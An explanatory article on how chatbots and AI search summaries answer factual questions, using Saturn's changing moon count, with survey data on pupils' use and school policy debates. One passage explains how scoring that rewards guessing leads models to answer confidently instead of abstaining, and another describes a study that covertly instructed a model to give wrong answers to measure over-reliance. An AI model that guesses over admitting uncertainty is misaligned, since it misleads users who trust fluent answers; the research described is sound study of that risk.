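# Chatbots as search tools for teachers and students without coding skills: use, errors and school rules

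## What happens when a chatbot answers a search question

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of a text. Chatbots require no knowledge of programming, so teachers and pupils now ask them many questions that they used to type into a search engine. Search engines have also started to show answers written by language models above their links. Schools disagree about how much of this to allow, and much of the disagreement is about how far pupils can trust the answers, which depends on where the answers come from.

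The number of Saturn's moons is a convenient example for tracing how a chatbot answers a search question, because it belongs to ordinary school science and the answer keeps changing. Astronomers had confirmed 82 moons by late 2019, 146 by 2023 and 274 in March 2025, when a single announcement added 128. Eleven more in March 2026 and seven in April brought the total to 292. The current count of 293 includes a moonlet inside the rings, added in June 2026, that the Cassini spacecraft had observed years earlier. NASA JPL's *Planetary Satellite Discovery Circumstances* is consistent with this figure, listing 460 moons of the planets and Pluto, excluding Earth's, of which 167 belong to bodies other than Saturn. The count includes only objects with confirmed orbits, since there is no agreed minimum size for a piece of ring material to qualify as a moon. The count will probably change again, because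 NASA launched the Roman Space Telescope around the start of September 2026, and according to The Planetary Society's *Who knew there were so many more moons?* astronomers can expect it to find about 200 more around Saturn.

### What a search engine does and what it leaves to the reader

Most of a search engine's work happens before anyone types a question. Google's guide for website owners divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. The web has no central register, so during crawling, programs called crawlers follow links from pages they have already visited to new ones and download the text, images and video there. They miss many pages because some site owners block crawlers and other pages require a login. During indexing, software analyses each page's words, title and images, groups pages with nearly the same content, picks one page to represent each group, and stores the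 result in a large database called the index. Google does not promise to index every page it processes.

When somebody types a query, the software looks up matching pages in the index and ranks them by what Google describes as hundreds of factors. These can include the user's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. The user gets a list of titles and addresses, with a line or two of text (a snippet) from each page.

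The reader then has to choose a link, open it, find the relevant sentence, look for a date, and compare the page with another one. For example, a reader checking how many moons Saturn has may find any of four outdated totals. A search in 2026 can still bring up Science News' *With 20 new moons, Saturn now has the most*, which gives 82. One stored copy of NASA's *Saturn Moons* gives 274, and an older copy gives 146. Space Daily's *Saturn now has at least 285 confirmed moons* (2026) gives 285.

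A pupil who opens only the top link will copy whichever of these totals it gives, and many people do search that way. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that users pay disproportionate attention to the highest-ranked results, and that ranking tends to favour pages that are already popular. A pupil who opens three links is better off, because the totals conflict and that is a reason to check the dates. But a pupil who then sensibly chooses the newest page will end up with 285, from the Space Daily article of 7 August 2026, which was already eight moons too low when it was published.

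### An answer from training alone

A language model without web access produces answers using internal numbers set during training, called parameters, rather than by looking things up in an index. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Further training on example conversations and people's ratings teaches the model to answer questions. Without this step, it might respond to a question with more questions. The developers then fix the parameters and release the model.

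To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again. After a question about Saturn's moons, certain numbers are likely because they often followed similar words in the training text. The model may reproduce some passages almost word for word, but the software doesn't look up the figure in a source during this process.

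The most predictable failure is an outdated answer, because training text stops at some date. A model whose text ended in 2024 would most likely answer 146, which was right at the time, and could not have 274 in its training text because no page had yet reported it. The likely answer is less clear for a model whose text runs into 2026, since that text would include 82, 146, 274 and 285 in unknown proportions. New totals have also had less time to spread. The figure 146 stood for almost two years and could reach encyclopaedias, quizzes and worksheets, while 293 dates only from June 2026.

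An answer that a chatbot gives from training alone also lacks the details a searcher would use to check it. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025) gave a split screen to 22 adults, recruited mainly through the University of Regensburg. The left half showed ordinary web results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. The right half was a chat window running GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and its answers had no links or indication of source. Today's models are far better, but their answers from training alone still lack these details. The number 146 on a NASA page comes with a publisher and often a date, but the same number in the chat window comes with neither.

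### An answer with retrieval

Most chatbots can now search the web before they write, a step called retrieval, but they don't always do so. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* explains that ChatGPT may search automatically, depending on the question, or the user can select search manually. A question about yesterday's football results needs a search. A question about a planet's moons may not seem to need one, but if the chatbot answers from its training data alone, the answer may be out of date with no sign of this to the user.

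When a chatbot runs a search, the software first rewrites the question. ChatGPT typically turns it into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, according to OpenAI. In Google's version, which it calls "query fan-out", the model generates several related queries at once. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might become separate searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The search system then returns pages, and the software selects passages from them and gives these to the model with the original question. The model writes an answer and attaches links. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

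The model still produces one likely token after another, but the text it continues now includes a passage from the search with a number in it, which makes that number much more likely to appear in the answer. This is why retrieval helps so much with recent facts, and why the answer depends so heavily on what the search found.

An error can start when the software rewrites the pupil's question. If it searches for the 128 new moons of Saturn announced in 2025, it will find good pages about that announcement and answer 274. The error can also come from the page it finds. The 2019 Science News article is sound journalism, but its headline contains the word "now", and a passage taken from it keeps that word and may lose the date. Preferring recent pages would remove that article but rank Space Daily's higher.

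Selecting passages is also difficult, even from the best source for this question. NASA JPL's list has one row for each moon, ordered by planet outward from the Sun. A system that passes only the beginning of a long page to the model would include the total of 460 moons, the two moons of Mars and the 115 of Jupiter, but cut the text off before Saturn.

A model can misread a passage even when it has found the right one. The article *Astronomers keep finding new moons of Jupiter and Saturn*, on the March 2026 discoveries, gives the two planets' totals as "101 and 285, respectively" in one sentence and 442 moons for the whole solar system in the next. Only the order of the names shows that 285 is Saturn's total. In the University of British Columbia's release *Saturn still reigns supreme as moon king with 128 new moons*, an astronomer mentions finding 128 new moons, which a careless reader could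 mistake for the total. According to Space Daily's headline, Saturn has at least 285 moons. That is still literally true with 293 in the catalogue, but a summary that leaves out "at least" would be false.

A chatbot's link can be wrong even when its text is right. A model may write the correct figure, 293, but link to a page that gives 285, because that page was among those it fetched and is about the right subject. The same process that wrote the sentence usually added the citation mark beside it, though readers may assume that somebody checked the claim against the source. OpenAI warns that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the cited source, check that it supports the answer and see when it was published. Pupils had to check sources when they used a search engine too, but now they have to do it after reading a finished answer.

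### AI search summaries

An AI search summary is a model-written answer that appears on a search engine's results page, above the links or in place of them. Google calls its version AI Overviews and also offers a more conversational search called AI Mode. Both work by retrieval, meaning that Google's ranking systems fetch pages from the ordinary search index and the model writes a response from them. Links to supporting pages appear alongside. Any errors in the ranking therefore affect the summary too. The summary may also draw on fewer pages than the list beneath it, because Google shows a site in these features only if the site is included through Search Console, its control panel for site owners.

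The summary differs from a chatbot mostly in its setting, since the user typed a search and did not ask for a written answer. Google's software determines whether one appears. Google's *AI features and your website* describes AI Overviews as designed for queries where they add some benefit beyond ordinary results, and as a starting point for exploring links. The look of those links keeps changing, so advice to pupils about where to click may soon be out of date. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced the most recent updates to AI Mode and AI Overviews in May.

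Bink and colleagues built summaries of this kind for an experiment with 261 adults. Their software took the snippets from a page of Brave search results and passed them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, which wrote the overview. An overview can therefore be based on very little text, since a snippet may be a single sentence. If that sentence is "Saturn has 274 confirmed moons", it gives the model no indication that it is more than a year old.

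A summary can get the Saturn question wrong in every way that a chatbot with retrieval can, but the error is easier to spot because the ordinary results are often still listed below, and their snippets may show two or three other totals. It is less certain that anyone looks at them. Bink and colleagues cite earlier studies in which direct answers at the top of a results page drew a disproportionate share of attention and discouraged people from exploring the rest.

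### Hallucination, grounding and abstention

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. It may be an invention, such as a moon that no astronomer has named or a NASA press release that never existed. It may also be an outdated fact. A model that gives 146 as today's total is repeating a number that used to be correct, but a pupil who copies it down is still wrong. Some writers use the word only for inventions and treat outdated facts separately. The difference matters to teachers mainly because a fresh search may correct an outdated fact but will not necessarily correct an invented one.

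An answer is grounded if the sources that the model received or cites support its claims. Grounding is easy to confuse with truth. A chatbot that answers 285 and links to the Space Daily article gives a grounded answer that is out of date. If it answers 293 with the same link, the answer is true but ungrounded, and a pupil who checks the link will reasonably conclude that the chatbot got it wrong. Finding the number on the cited page shows only that the answer matches its source. Checking whether the source is right requires looking at other pages.

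A model abstains when it outputs "I don't know" instead of a guess. Abstaining completely on the number of Saturn's moons would be overcautious. A better answer gives the latest total in the sources, with its date, and mentions that the number changes often. Models can produce such answers, but developers have often tested and trained them in ways that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with probability *p* of guessing right scores *p* points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is better however small *p* is. If the test also deducts *k* points for each wrong answer, the average for a guess becomes *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Guessing then beats abstaining only when *p* is above 50% for a one-point penalty, or 75% for a three-point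 penalty. As teachers who have set multiple-choice papers will know, a test without a penalty encourages guessing, and a model tuned on such tests learns to answer every question.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Pupils who ask the same question can get different answers partly because chatbots commonly deliberately pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability or something close to it. This makes the text more varied and less repetitive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model about to give a number assigns 146 a probability of 0.6, 274 a probability of 0.3 and 82 a probability of 0.1. Software that always chose the most likely token would give every pupil 146. With random selection, in a class of thirty, about eighteen pupils would get 146, nine would get 274 and three would get 82.

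Retrieval reduces this variation in answers when all the fetched pages agree, and adds new sources of variation when they don't. The software may search for one pupil but not another, or phrase the queries differently. The search index changes from day to day, and results can vary with location and language. In workspaces for schools and universities, OpenAI makes ChatGPT's search function subject to administrators' settings and usage limits, so a pupil may get an answer based on training alone when using a school account and one based on a web search at home.

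Earlier messages in a chat can also affect the answer. Mayerhofer and colleagues' system sent the model the entire chat so far with every new message, and chatbots generally work in much the same way. If a pupil has just been discussing a 2019 textbook, the text that the model continues already contains old numbers. The wording of the question matters too. A pupil who asks "Why does Saturn have 82 moons?" instead of "How many moons does Saturn have?" gives the model a false premise, which it may repeat in its answer.

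Two people who type the same words into a search engine may see different results, just as they may get different answers from a chatbot. But people who open the same link will normally read the same text, so a teacher can direct the whole class to it. The class can't open a pupil's chatbot answer in this way unless the pupil saves or shares the conversation.

### Why fluent wording carries no information about accuracy

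In the invented class above, the three pupils who got 82 read a sentence as well formed as those the other twenty-seven read, although the model had given 82 a probability of one in ten. The model learned grammar, tone and layout from a vast amount of competent prose, and it can write an equally fluent sentence around any number that fits. Its internal probabilities may give some indication of how reliable an answer is, but the screen does not show them, and a phrase such as "I'm confident that" is also generated as a sequence of likely tokens.

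Most people stumble when they explain a subject they don't know, so a clear, unhesitating explanation from a person is weak evidence that they understand it. Applying the same reasoning to a chatbot misleads readers, because a language model writes just as fluently when its answer is wrong.

The experiment by Bink and colleagues shows the separation clearly. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the model give the wrong answer whenever a participant tried to get a direct answer to the medical question under study. The model could have written a correct overview, but it wrote an incorrect one from the same kind of search results and in the usual authoritative style. The researchers wanted to detect over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong answer because the user trusts the tool more than its accuracy warrants. Someone who accepts a correct answer without checking has not over-relied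 in this sense, so researchers need cases where the tool is wrong to observe it.

Mayerhofer and colleagues, whose participants also worked on health questions, found that people often misplaced their trust in both halves of the screen, particularly the chat, where ease of use and "seemingly perfect answers" led people to trust it. They also describe "trust transference", an effect from an earlier study by Capra and Arguello in which people believed unfamiliar information from a chatbot because it came alongside facts they already knew. For example, a chatbot might tell a ten-year-old that Saturn has rings, that its largest moon is Titan, that Titan is bigger than the planet Mercury, and that Saturn has 146 moons. Only the moon count is wrong. The child has no means of judging it, but may believe it because the child knows about the rings and may have heard of Titan.

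## Who searches with chatbots, and what skill it takes

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of them had used a chatbot to search for information and 54% had used one for help with schoolwork. Both figures include teenagers who had done so only once. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 45% did not use one for schoolwork at all.

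Among all teenagers, 48% had used a chatbot to research a topic for school. In *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, the California School Boards Association mistakenly reported this as 48% of chatbot users. Since 64% of teenagers use chatbots, that would be only about 31% of all teenagers. The correct figure means that three out of four teenage chatbot users have researched a school topic this way.

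The 57% is probably the better measure of looking things up, because researching a topic could mean checking a date or asking for a complete essay outline. That figure also includes searches unrelated to school, however. Fewer teenagers had used a chatbot to solve a maths problem (43%), summarise an article, book or video (42%) or edit their own writing (35%).

### Younger children and other countries

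Most American children start using chatbots before they are teenagers. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 by the US non-profit Common Sense Media. Of those aged 9 to 12, 58% had used a chatbot, rising to 77% at ages 16 and 17. More of the children surveyed (75%) had come across AI search summaries than had used a chatbot. Because these summaries appear unasked, some children now search with a language model without choosing to.

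Few younger students turn to a chatbot first for help with schoolwork. When Common Sense Media asked young people where they would go first, 14% of 9- to 12-year-olds chose a chatbot, compared with 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds. A trusted adult was the most common choice overall, at 58%.

Parents give much lower figures. In May 2025 the Pew Research Center found that only about one in ten parents of a child aged 5 to 12 said the child used chatbots. Some of the gap comes from the younger ages and the earlier date, but parents also tend to miss what their children do. In Pew's teenage survey, about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, compared with 64% of the teenagers. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, has published figures from a 2026 Common Sense Media survey in the European Union, in which 56% of young people used AI to look for information or facts but only 39% of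 parents thought their children did. Parents overestimated AI use for schoolwork, putting it at 59% when the young people reported 48%.

The largest European survey, by the research network EU Kids Online (2026), covered 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries during 2025. The questions covered use of generative AI, which includes image generators as well as chatbots, in the past month. On average 72% had used it, from 45% of those aged 9 and 10 to 86% of those aged 15 and 16. The figure was 94% in Austria and 40% in Ireland. The Czech figure is 100% in every age group, which is hard to believe and may reflect how the team there collected or coded the answers. Leaving it out lowers the average to about 70%.

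In the European questionnaire, 33% of the children said they had used AI to write essays or stories for school, and 35% to summarise or explain a longer text. The questionnaire had no item for looking up a fact, so searches presumably fall under "something else", which 29% ticked.

Irish figures separate looking up information from producing schoolwork. In 2025, the online-safety charity CyberSafeKids found that 19% of children aged 8 to 12 and 28% of those aged 12 to 15 used AI to look up information, as the Cork Independent reported. Only 9% and 7% used it to produce schoolwork. A year later the charity surveyed more than 7,000 pupils, and the shares using AI for schoolwork and homework had risen to 18% and 27%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Children's use of AI has 'exploded' in last 12 months, experts warn*. In the US, the Family Online Safety Institute's *Parents Are Underestimating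 Their Kids' Digital Lives* found that children's use of generative AI rose 13 points between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, then levelled off by spring 2026.

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reports in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 in Britain use AI. It also noticed that many children did not seem to distinguish between AI tools. That is a problem for every survey here, because a child who reads an AI summary on Google may not report it as using AI.

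There is less evidence on how teachers use chatbots for searching. Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation found in 2025 that 60% of US public-school teachers had used an AI tool for work during the school year, and about a third used one every week. Those figures include uses such as lesson planning and making worksheets, so the share who look things up with a chatbot could be much smaller. EU Kids Online interviewed 244 teenagers, who described very uneven practice among their teachers. One Maltese boy's history teacher told the class to ask ChatGPT if they didn't understand a task, while other teachers at his school warned pupils not to depend on it for homework.

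### What programming would add

Asking a chatbot a question takes no code, but programming helps when somebody wants hundreds of answers. Companies that sell access to language models usually provide an application programming interface, or API, which lets a program send text to the model and collect the reply. With a short script, a researcher could ask a thousand times how many moons Saturn has, vary the wording, repeat the test with other models and count how often each answer appears. The researcher could also control settings that a chat window usually hides, such as how much randomness the software uses when it picks each token.

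Measuring a chatbot's error rate accurately takes many answers. Suppose that a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in ten, at random. If thirty pupils ask it separately, the chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, so a class can discover without any code that the chatbot is unreliable on that question. With thirty answers, though, the class can estimate the error rate only to within about eleven percentage points either way, compared with about two for a thousand answers.

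A pupil with one question needs to know whether that particular answer is right. Knowing the chatbot's error rate doesn't settle this, and asking again doesn't help if the chatbot keeps finding the same outdated page. Opening a second source helps more than repeating the question, and it requires only a browser.

### Framing the question

The text a user types to a chatbot is called a prompt, and for a while it seemed that writing prompts might become a technical skill. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) gave people with no background in AI a tool for improving a chatbot with plain-language instructions, without code. Participants tried changes as they thought of them instead of testing systematically. They often drew general conclusions from a single success or failure, and they expected instructions to work as they would on another person. The study used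 an earlier generation of models, and its participants were designing a chatbot for others to use, which is harder than asking one a question. Still, a pupil may generalise in the same way from one good answer about Saturn.

Later accounts differ on how hard prompting is. Some of the teenagers in the EU Kids Online interviews found chatbots self-explanatory and saw no need for lessons in writing prompts. In *Exploring undercurrents of learning tensions in an LLM-enhanced landscape* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), several of the 20 students at a US university found prompting slow and unrewarding, and one doubted they would ever find the right prompt, even though the researchers had picked people who rated their own skill with AI tools highly. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. A quick question needs little refining, but the university students had ten minutes to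 learn a whole topic and then write about it.

Framing a good question for a factual search takes no technical skill. It mostly means supplying what the software cannot infer. "How many confirmed moons does Saturn have today, and what is the date of your source?" is a better question than "Saturn moons?" because it asks for a date that the pupil can check. It also helps to leave out doubtful premises, such as the 82 moons assumed in the earlier question.

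Younger children had trouble searching long before chatbots. In *How Children Search the Internet with Keyword Interfaces*, Druin and colleagues (2009) studied children aged 7, 9 and 11 and found that spelling, typing, writing a query and understanding the results could stop them from finding what they needed. A chatbot helps with part of this because it accepts whole sentences, handles most misspellings and gives an answer instead of a list of results. But it can't supply a detail that the child leaves out. A nine-year-old who asks how many moons "it" has, when no planet has come up earlier in the chat, still has to learn to name the planet.

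Language may matter more than phrasing. Many of the young Europeans interviewed by EU Kids Online said that chatbots made more errors in their own languages, and some had learned to switch. A 17-year-old Estonian boy usually began in Estonian and changed to English when he wanted something more specific. A 14-year-old Czech boy with weak English mostly used Czech. These are impressions from interviews, and the network did not test the chatbots' answers. If the impressions are right, a pupil's English affects the quality of the answers, and lessons on prompts will not fix that.

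### Spotting a bad answer and reading a source

Judging an answer takes some knowledge of the subject, and people often turn to a chatbot because they lack that knowledge. A student quoted by Divekar and colleagues said that someone who relies only on ChatGPT "can never tell if it's wrong or not". A teacher can judge answers about her own subject better than her pupils can, but she loses most of that advantage when she asks about another subject.

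General knowledge about chatbots is a partial substitute, but children's knowledge is uneven. In the 2026 Irish survey, only 5% of those aged 8 to 12 and 9% of those aged 12 to 15 believed that AI is always right. But only 35% of the American children surveyed by Common Sense Media knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. A child can know that a chatbot sometimes makes mistakes and still think that it normally checks its facts. Of the same American children, 73% had heard from a school or teacher what they should and shouldn't use AI for, but only 51% had heard how to tell whether its information is accurate.

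Divekar and colleagues argue that the central skill is shifting from judging sources to writing prompts and improving the output. Their students' experience fits this argument, because they complained that ChatGPT gave them no citations to check. The argument applies less well now that chatbots often attach links, because a pupil who opens one still has to read the source as carefully as any other searcher. EU Kids Online found that its more skilled interviewees compared AI answers with other sources, but this does not show whether most pupils do.

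### Why students choose one tool or the other

Young people most often say they use generative AI to save time. EU Kids Online asked children in six countries who had used it in the past month, and around two in five gave this reason. About a third said they could not find what they needed elsewhere, while only 12% said they trusted AI more than other sources. Saving time mattered to 18% of those aged 9 and 10 but to 51% of those aged 15 and 16, who presumably have more homework. In the interviews, a 17-year-old Italian called ChatGPT "basically my new Google", and an Austrian girl said she would otherwise have had to visit five websites and compare them. Comparing sites, which she was glad to avoid, can reveal that a total is outdated.

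Students in Divekar and colleagues' study each spent ten minutes learning how the internet or the power grid works with either ChatGPT or Google, then learned the other topic with the other tool. They answered questions just after using both. One student disliked that Google sent her through three websites with three different explanations when she wanted one simple explanation to start from. Students also liked being able to ask ChatGPT for an explanation at an eighth-grader's level without feeling judged.

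The students preferred Google when they wanted depth, a range of opinions or something to cite. One enjoyed finding things there that she had not been looking for, and another worried about what her professors would think of an inaccurate submission. The group was small and mainly made up of business students with good grades, so these preferences suggest possible reasons but are a poor guide to how common each one is.

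One student trusted ChatGPT's answers about the internet and the power grid because information about them had been around for so long that he thought the chatbot could hardly get them wrong. This is a fair rule of thumb for settled topics, but students have to know which topics are settled, and some facts that look settled, such as the number of moons around a planet, are not.

*What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (Pitts and Motamedi, 2026) reports a survey of 229 undergraduates at a large US university. The researchers asked how far students agreed with statements about chatbots, then modelled which beliefs went with an intention to use chatbots for learning. Perceived usefulness had the strongest direct link, with a standardised coefficient of 0.385. A student one standard deviation higher on usefulness would be expected to score 0.385 standard deviations higher on intention, with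 the other beliefs held equal. Enjoyment came next, at 0.247. Neither ease of use nor trust had a statistically significant direct link.

Ease may still matter, because students who found chatbots easy to use also tended to find them useful, which connected ease indirectly with intention to use them. About 90% of the sample had used chatbots before, and ease is unlikely to explain much of the difference in intention among people who already find a tool easy. Trust is harder to interpret, because the students' answers about trust and usefulness were so closely related that the model could barely separate them. The study also measured everything at one time and included no questions about search engines, so it can't show why anyone would choose a chatbot over Google.

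The questionnaire measured usefulness by whether students agreed that a chatbot helps with learning, gives support when needed and makes learning less frustrating. Pitts and Motamedi point out that a student could agree because the chatbot explained a difficult idea or because it did the assignment.

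## Three views of what schools should allow

The people who make school rules disagree in large part over whether a chatbot explained the idea or did the assignment. Some would let pupils question a chatbot as freely as they use a search engine. Others would allow it once an adult has chosen the tool, the task and the age group. A growing movement of parents and teachers wants to keep chatbots away from pupils, especially younger ones. In September 2026 it won one-year moratoriums in New York, for pupils up to eighth grade, and in Los Angeles, on district devices.

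These positions overlap a good deal. Few people argue in print for giving a ten-year-old an unrestricted chatbot at school. Google, which supplies a chatbot to schools, asks for adult supervision, and New York's moratorium has exceptions for some disabled pupils and English learners.

### Open access

The fullest argument for wide access comes from Google, which sells AI products. *AI and the Future of Learning* (2025), by Gomes, Phillips and colleagues at the company, begins by distinguishing between getting information and understanding it. It argues that the internet solved much of the first problem, whereas "AI increases our ability to understand and apply that information". A pupil who finds a NASA page about Saturn has the information, but she is not much better off if she doesn't understand the phrase "confirmed orbit", and she can't ask the page to explain it.

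Their next premise is that people are most curious about things that seem learnable, and that AI can "strip away jargon" and fit an explanation to the learner's background. They connect this with the zone of proximal development, educational psychology's term for the range of tasks a learner can manage with help but not yet alone. That range differs from pupil to pupil, while a web page has one reading level for everybody. With a chatbot, pupils can ask a question in their own words, request a simpler answer, and then ask why pieces of Saturn's rings don't count as moons.

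The argument also depends on whether pupils have other help. Many get stuck on homework with nobody to ask, and Gomes and colleagues propose AI as an "inexpensive, non-judgemental, always-available tutor". They cite strong evidence that frequent tutoring by humans raises achievement, including for pupils from low-income families. But they acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how much of the benefit comes from a knowledgeable coach and how much from contact with someone who cares about the pupil. If it is mostly the contact, the findings on human tutors are weak evidence that chatbots would help.

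The case for chatbots is probably strongest for disabled pupils and for those still learning the language they are taught in. Gomes and colleagues point out that a pupil with an internet connection may still find little in her own language, in a format she can use, or at her level, and that AI can convert material into other forms. Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), the main statement of the case against, acknowledges research that found chatbots "promising" for multilingual learners in some areas, but adds that they failed these learners in others.

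Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who founded the group Parents for AI Caution and helped write the Fairplay statement, distrusts the way school systems use this argument. In *A Week Inside*, she reports a conversation with the father of a child who uses an assistive communication device. He told her that disabled children are often used to justify bringing in AI, even though they are the most likely to end up in front of screens all day. The argument and his objection can both be right. A tool that reads a page aloud or simplifies it may be the only way a child can follow a lesson, which is a good reason to give it to that child but a weak reason to give it to the whole class.

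Supporters of access can also point out that a ban on chatbots sends pupils back to web search, which has faults of its own. The University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) describes a case involving Emily Bender, a linguist at the university and one of the best-known critics of chatbots as search tools. In March 2020 a friend who needed medical attention asked her whether to go to the emergency room. Bender searched Google for a 24-hour advice nurse, saw a number for her own university's service in a snippet, and passed it on. Her friend was not on a compatible medical plan, a requirement the snippet left out. Bender missed the problem even though she is an expert on language technology and the number came from a reputable institution. The case is a fair objection to comparing chatbots with an ideal search engine, but it doesn't show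 that chatbots do better, and a page of results at least puts other sources next to the bad one.

#### Use at home and the question of fairness

Another common argument for access is that pupils will use chatbots anyway. Ross (2026) argues in the newsletter piece *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future* that a school can control its own devices, but a pupil can still open ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude on a personal phone. The premise is well supported for teenagers, since more than half of the Americans in the Pew survey had used a chatbot for schoolwork. It is weaker for younger children, few of whom turn to a chatbot first. It also doesn't justify open access. Ross concludes that schools should teach pupils when to use AI, when not to, and which thinking to do themselves, which is an argument for supervised use.

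Jean-Claude Brizard, who used to teach and run schools in New York and now heads Digital Promise, a non-profit concerned with technology and equity, calls the New York policy a "knee-jerk reaction" (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). He argues that the restriction will hurt poorer children, because children of middle- and upper-income parents will learn to use AI whatever the school does.

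Clancy agrees that AI is an equity issue but argues that it makes inequality worse. She cites Kaliris Salas-Ramirez, a neuroscientist and fellow campaigner, who says that white families have the power to opt out while Black and Hispanic children have to use the tools. Fairplay's signatories expect schools with little money to rely on AI tutors while well-resourced schools keep human teachers. Google's paper raises a different concern, the "5% problem", which is that the pupils who get the most out of AI may be those who were already highly motivated.

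Brizard and Clancy agree that the decision will affect poorer children most, but they disagree about whether the effects are good. An appeal to fairness can't settle that. Withholding chatbots from children who can't get them elsewhere is unfair if chatbots help children learn, but if they hinder learning, it is unfair to give them to the children who have the fewest human teachers.

#### Why the Google authors stop short of open access

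The main objection to open access is that pupils will accept wrong answers and stop thinking. Gomes and colleagues call hallucination "a primary concern", but say that its rates have fallen sharply, leaving the harder problem of deciding which sources a model should rely on. They also discuss "metacognitive laziness", in which a pupil hands over the planning and checking that learning requires, and propose better design as the answer. Gomes and Ibrahim (2025), announcing the paper in *AI and learning*, give the example of Guided Learning, a mode in Google's Gemini that leads a pupil towards an answer through questions and steps.

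However, the pupil or someone else has to choose that mode. Gomes and colleagues say that experts and educators should supervise AI learning tools, and that schools need to consider the right age and setting. They also admit that earlier waves of education technology came with similar promises, many of which went unmet. Their case ends up supporting access under adult control.

Schools thus more often drift into open access than argue for it. Clancy, an opponent, wrote of New York in spring 2026 that its education department let any classroom use any AI for any reason, provided the product met "dubious privacy standards". Mills Rodrigo (2026) explains in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that the city's draft guidance from March sorted uses by traffic-light colours. It put almost all pupil use under yellow, which left the decision to each teacher, so a pupil's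 access would have depended on which teacher she had.

### Supervised use

Charleston County in South Carolina, a district of 50,000 pupils, adopted supervised use after consulting its pupils and teachers. Focus groups showed that pupils used AI everywhere and without guidance, and that both pupils and teachers wanted clear rules, according to the Associated Press report *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (ABC News, 2026). The district wrote a policy, then arranged training for teachers and for middle and high school pupils. The pupils' course covers situations such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper, warns that the chatbot may invent studies, and advises: "Always verify any factual information you get from GenAI."

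The broad argument for such programmes is that pupils use chatbots even though chatbots make mistakes, and that pupils who have seen the mistakes and practised checking will trust the answers less blindly. Adults, on this view, can keep the remaining risk small by deciding which tool pupils use, for what, and from what age. Los Angeles had all of these elements in its rules before the moratorium. Dale (2026) reported for the Los Angeles news site LAist that pupils could use AI tools from the age of 13, at a teacher's direction, once they had completed a lesson on digital citizenship. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the school board's AI committee, said the aim was to protect pupils' health and development while "truly preparing our students for the world".

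Supervising the use of AI can also mean refusing to use it. Rebecca Winthrop, who directs the Center for Universal Education at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told the Associated Press that good AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it". After the moratoriums, Brookings' *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026) recommended that schools slow down without ending all use, keep to vetted tools, and win back families' trust before expanding. Some parents' representatives had accepted a version of this approach earlier in the year. When the New York City Department of Education (2026) published its draft guidance, Thomas Sheppard, who had worked on it through a data privacy group, welcomed it as a milestone but also said that "we as a community do not fully understand how it works".

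#### Can a teacher supervise thirty chats?

Opponents doubt that teachers can really supervise pupils' use of chatbots. Fairplay's signatories argue that chatbots produce so much text, so unpredictably, that it is "virtually impossible" for teachers to catch or correct the misinformation their pupils receive. Suppose, for illustration, that thirty pupils each ask four questions in a lesson and the chatbot is right 95% of the time. About six of the 120 answers would be wrong, and the teacher wouldn't know which. Reading all 120 at thirty seconds each would take an hour.

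A supporter can answer that a teacher doesn't need to read everything if she picks the task well. If all thirty pupils ask the same question and she knows the answer, one or two of them will probably get a wrong answer, and the class can find it by comparing screens. This is good practice in checking, but the easiest chatbot task to supervise is one where the teacher already knows the answer and nobody really needs to look it up. Such a task does much less for a pupil who wants to know something the teacher doesn't.

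Bellwether's *Productive Struggle* (2025) opens with a scene in a ninth-grade English class where pupils are using the same AI tool for the same science fiction assignment. Mateo has ideas but can't find the words, Jada uses the tool's odd suggestions to come up with her own ideas, and Laila pastes in the first thing it gives her. A rule about which products pupils may use would treat all three the same, and the teacher, who is kneeling by Mateo's desk, may not see what Laila is doing.

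In Charleston, the trainer Amanda Bickerstaff asked an AI tool for a map of the world and got one with Mali spelled "Mail" and Egypt labelled "Sopth". She recommends the exercise for teaching pupils not to trust the tools too much. The audience laughed, because adults can see at once that Egypt isn't called Sopth. But a sentence saying that Saturn has 146 moons looks normal even if the number is wrong. A child who has seen only the map might conclude that AI errors are easy to spot, so the exercise needs a second example with an error that pupils can find only by checking.

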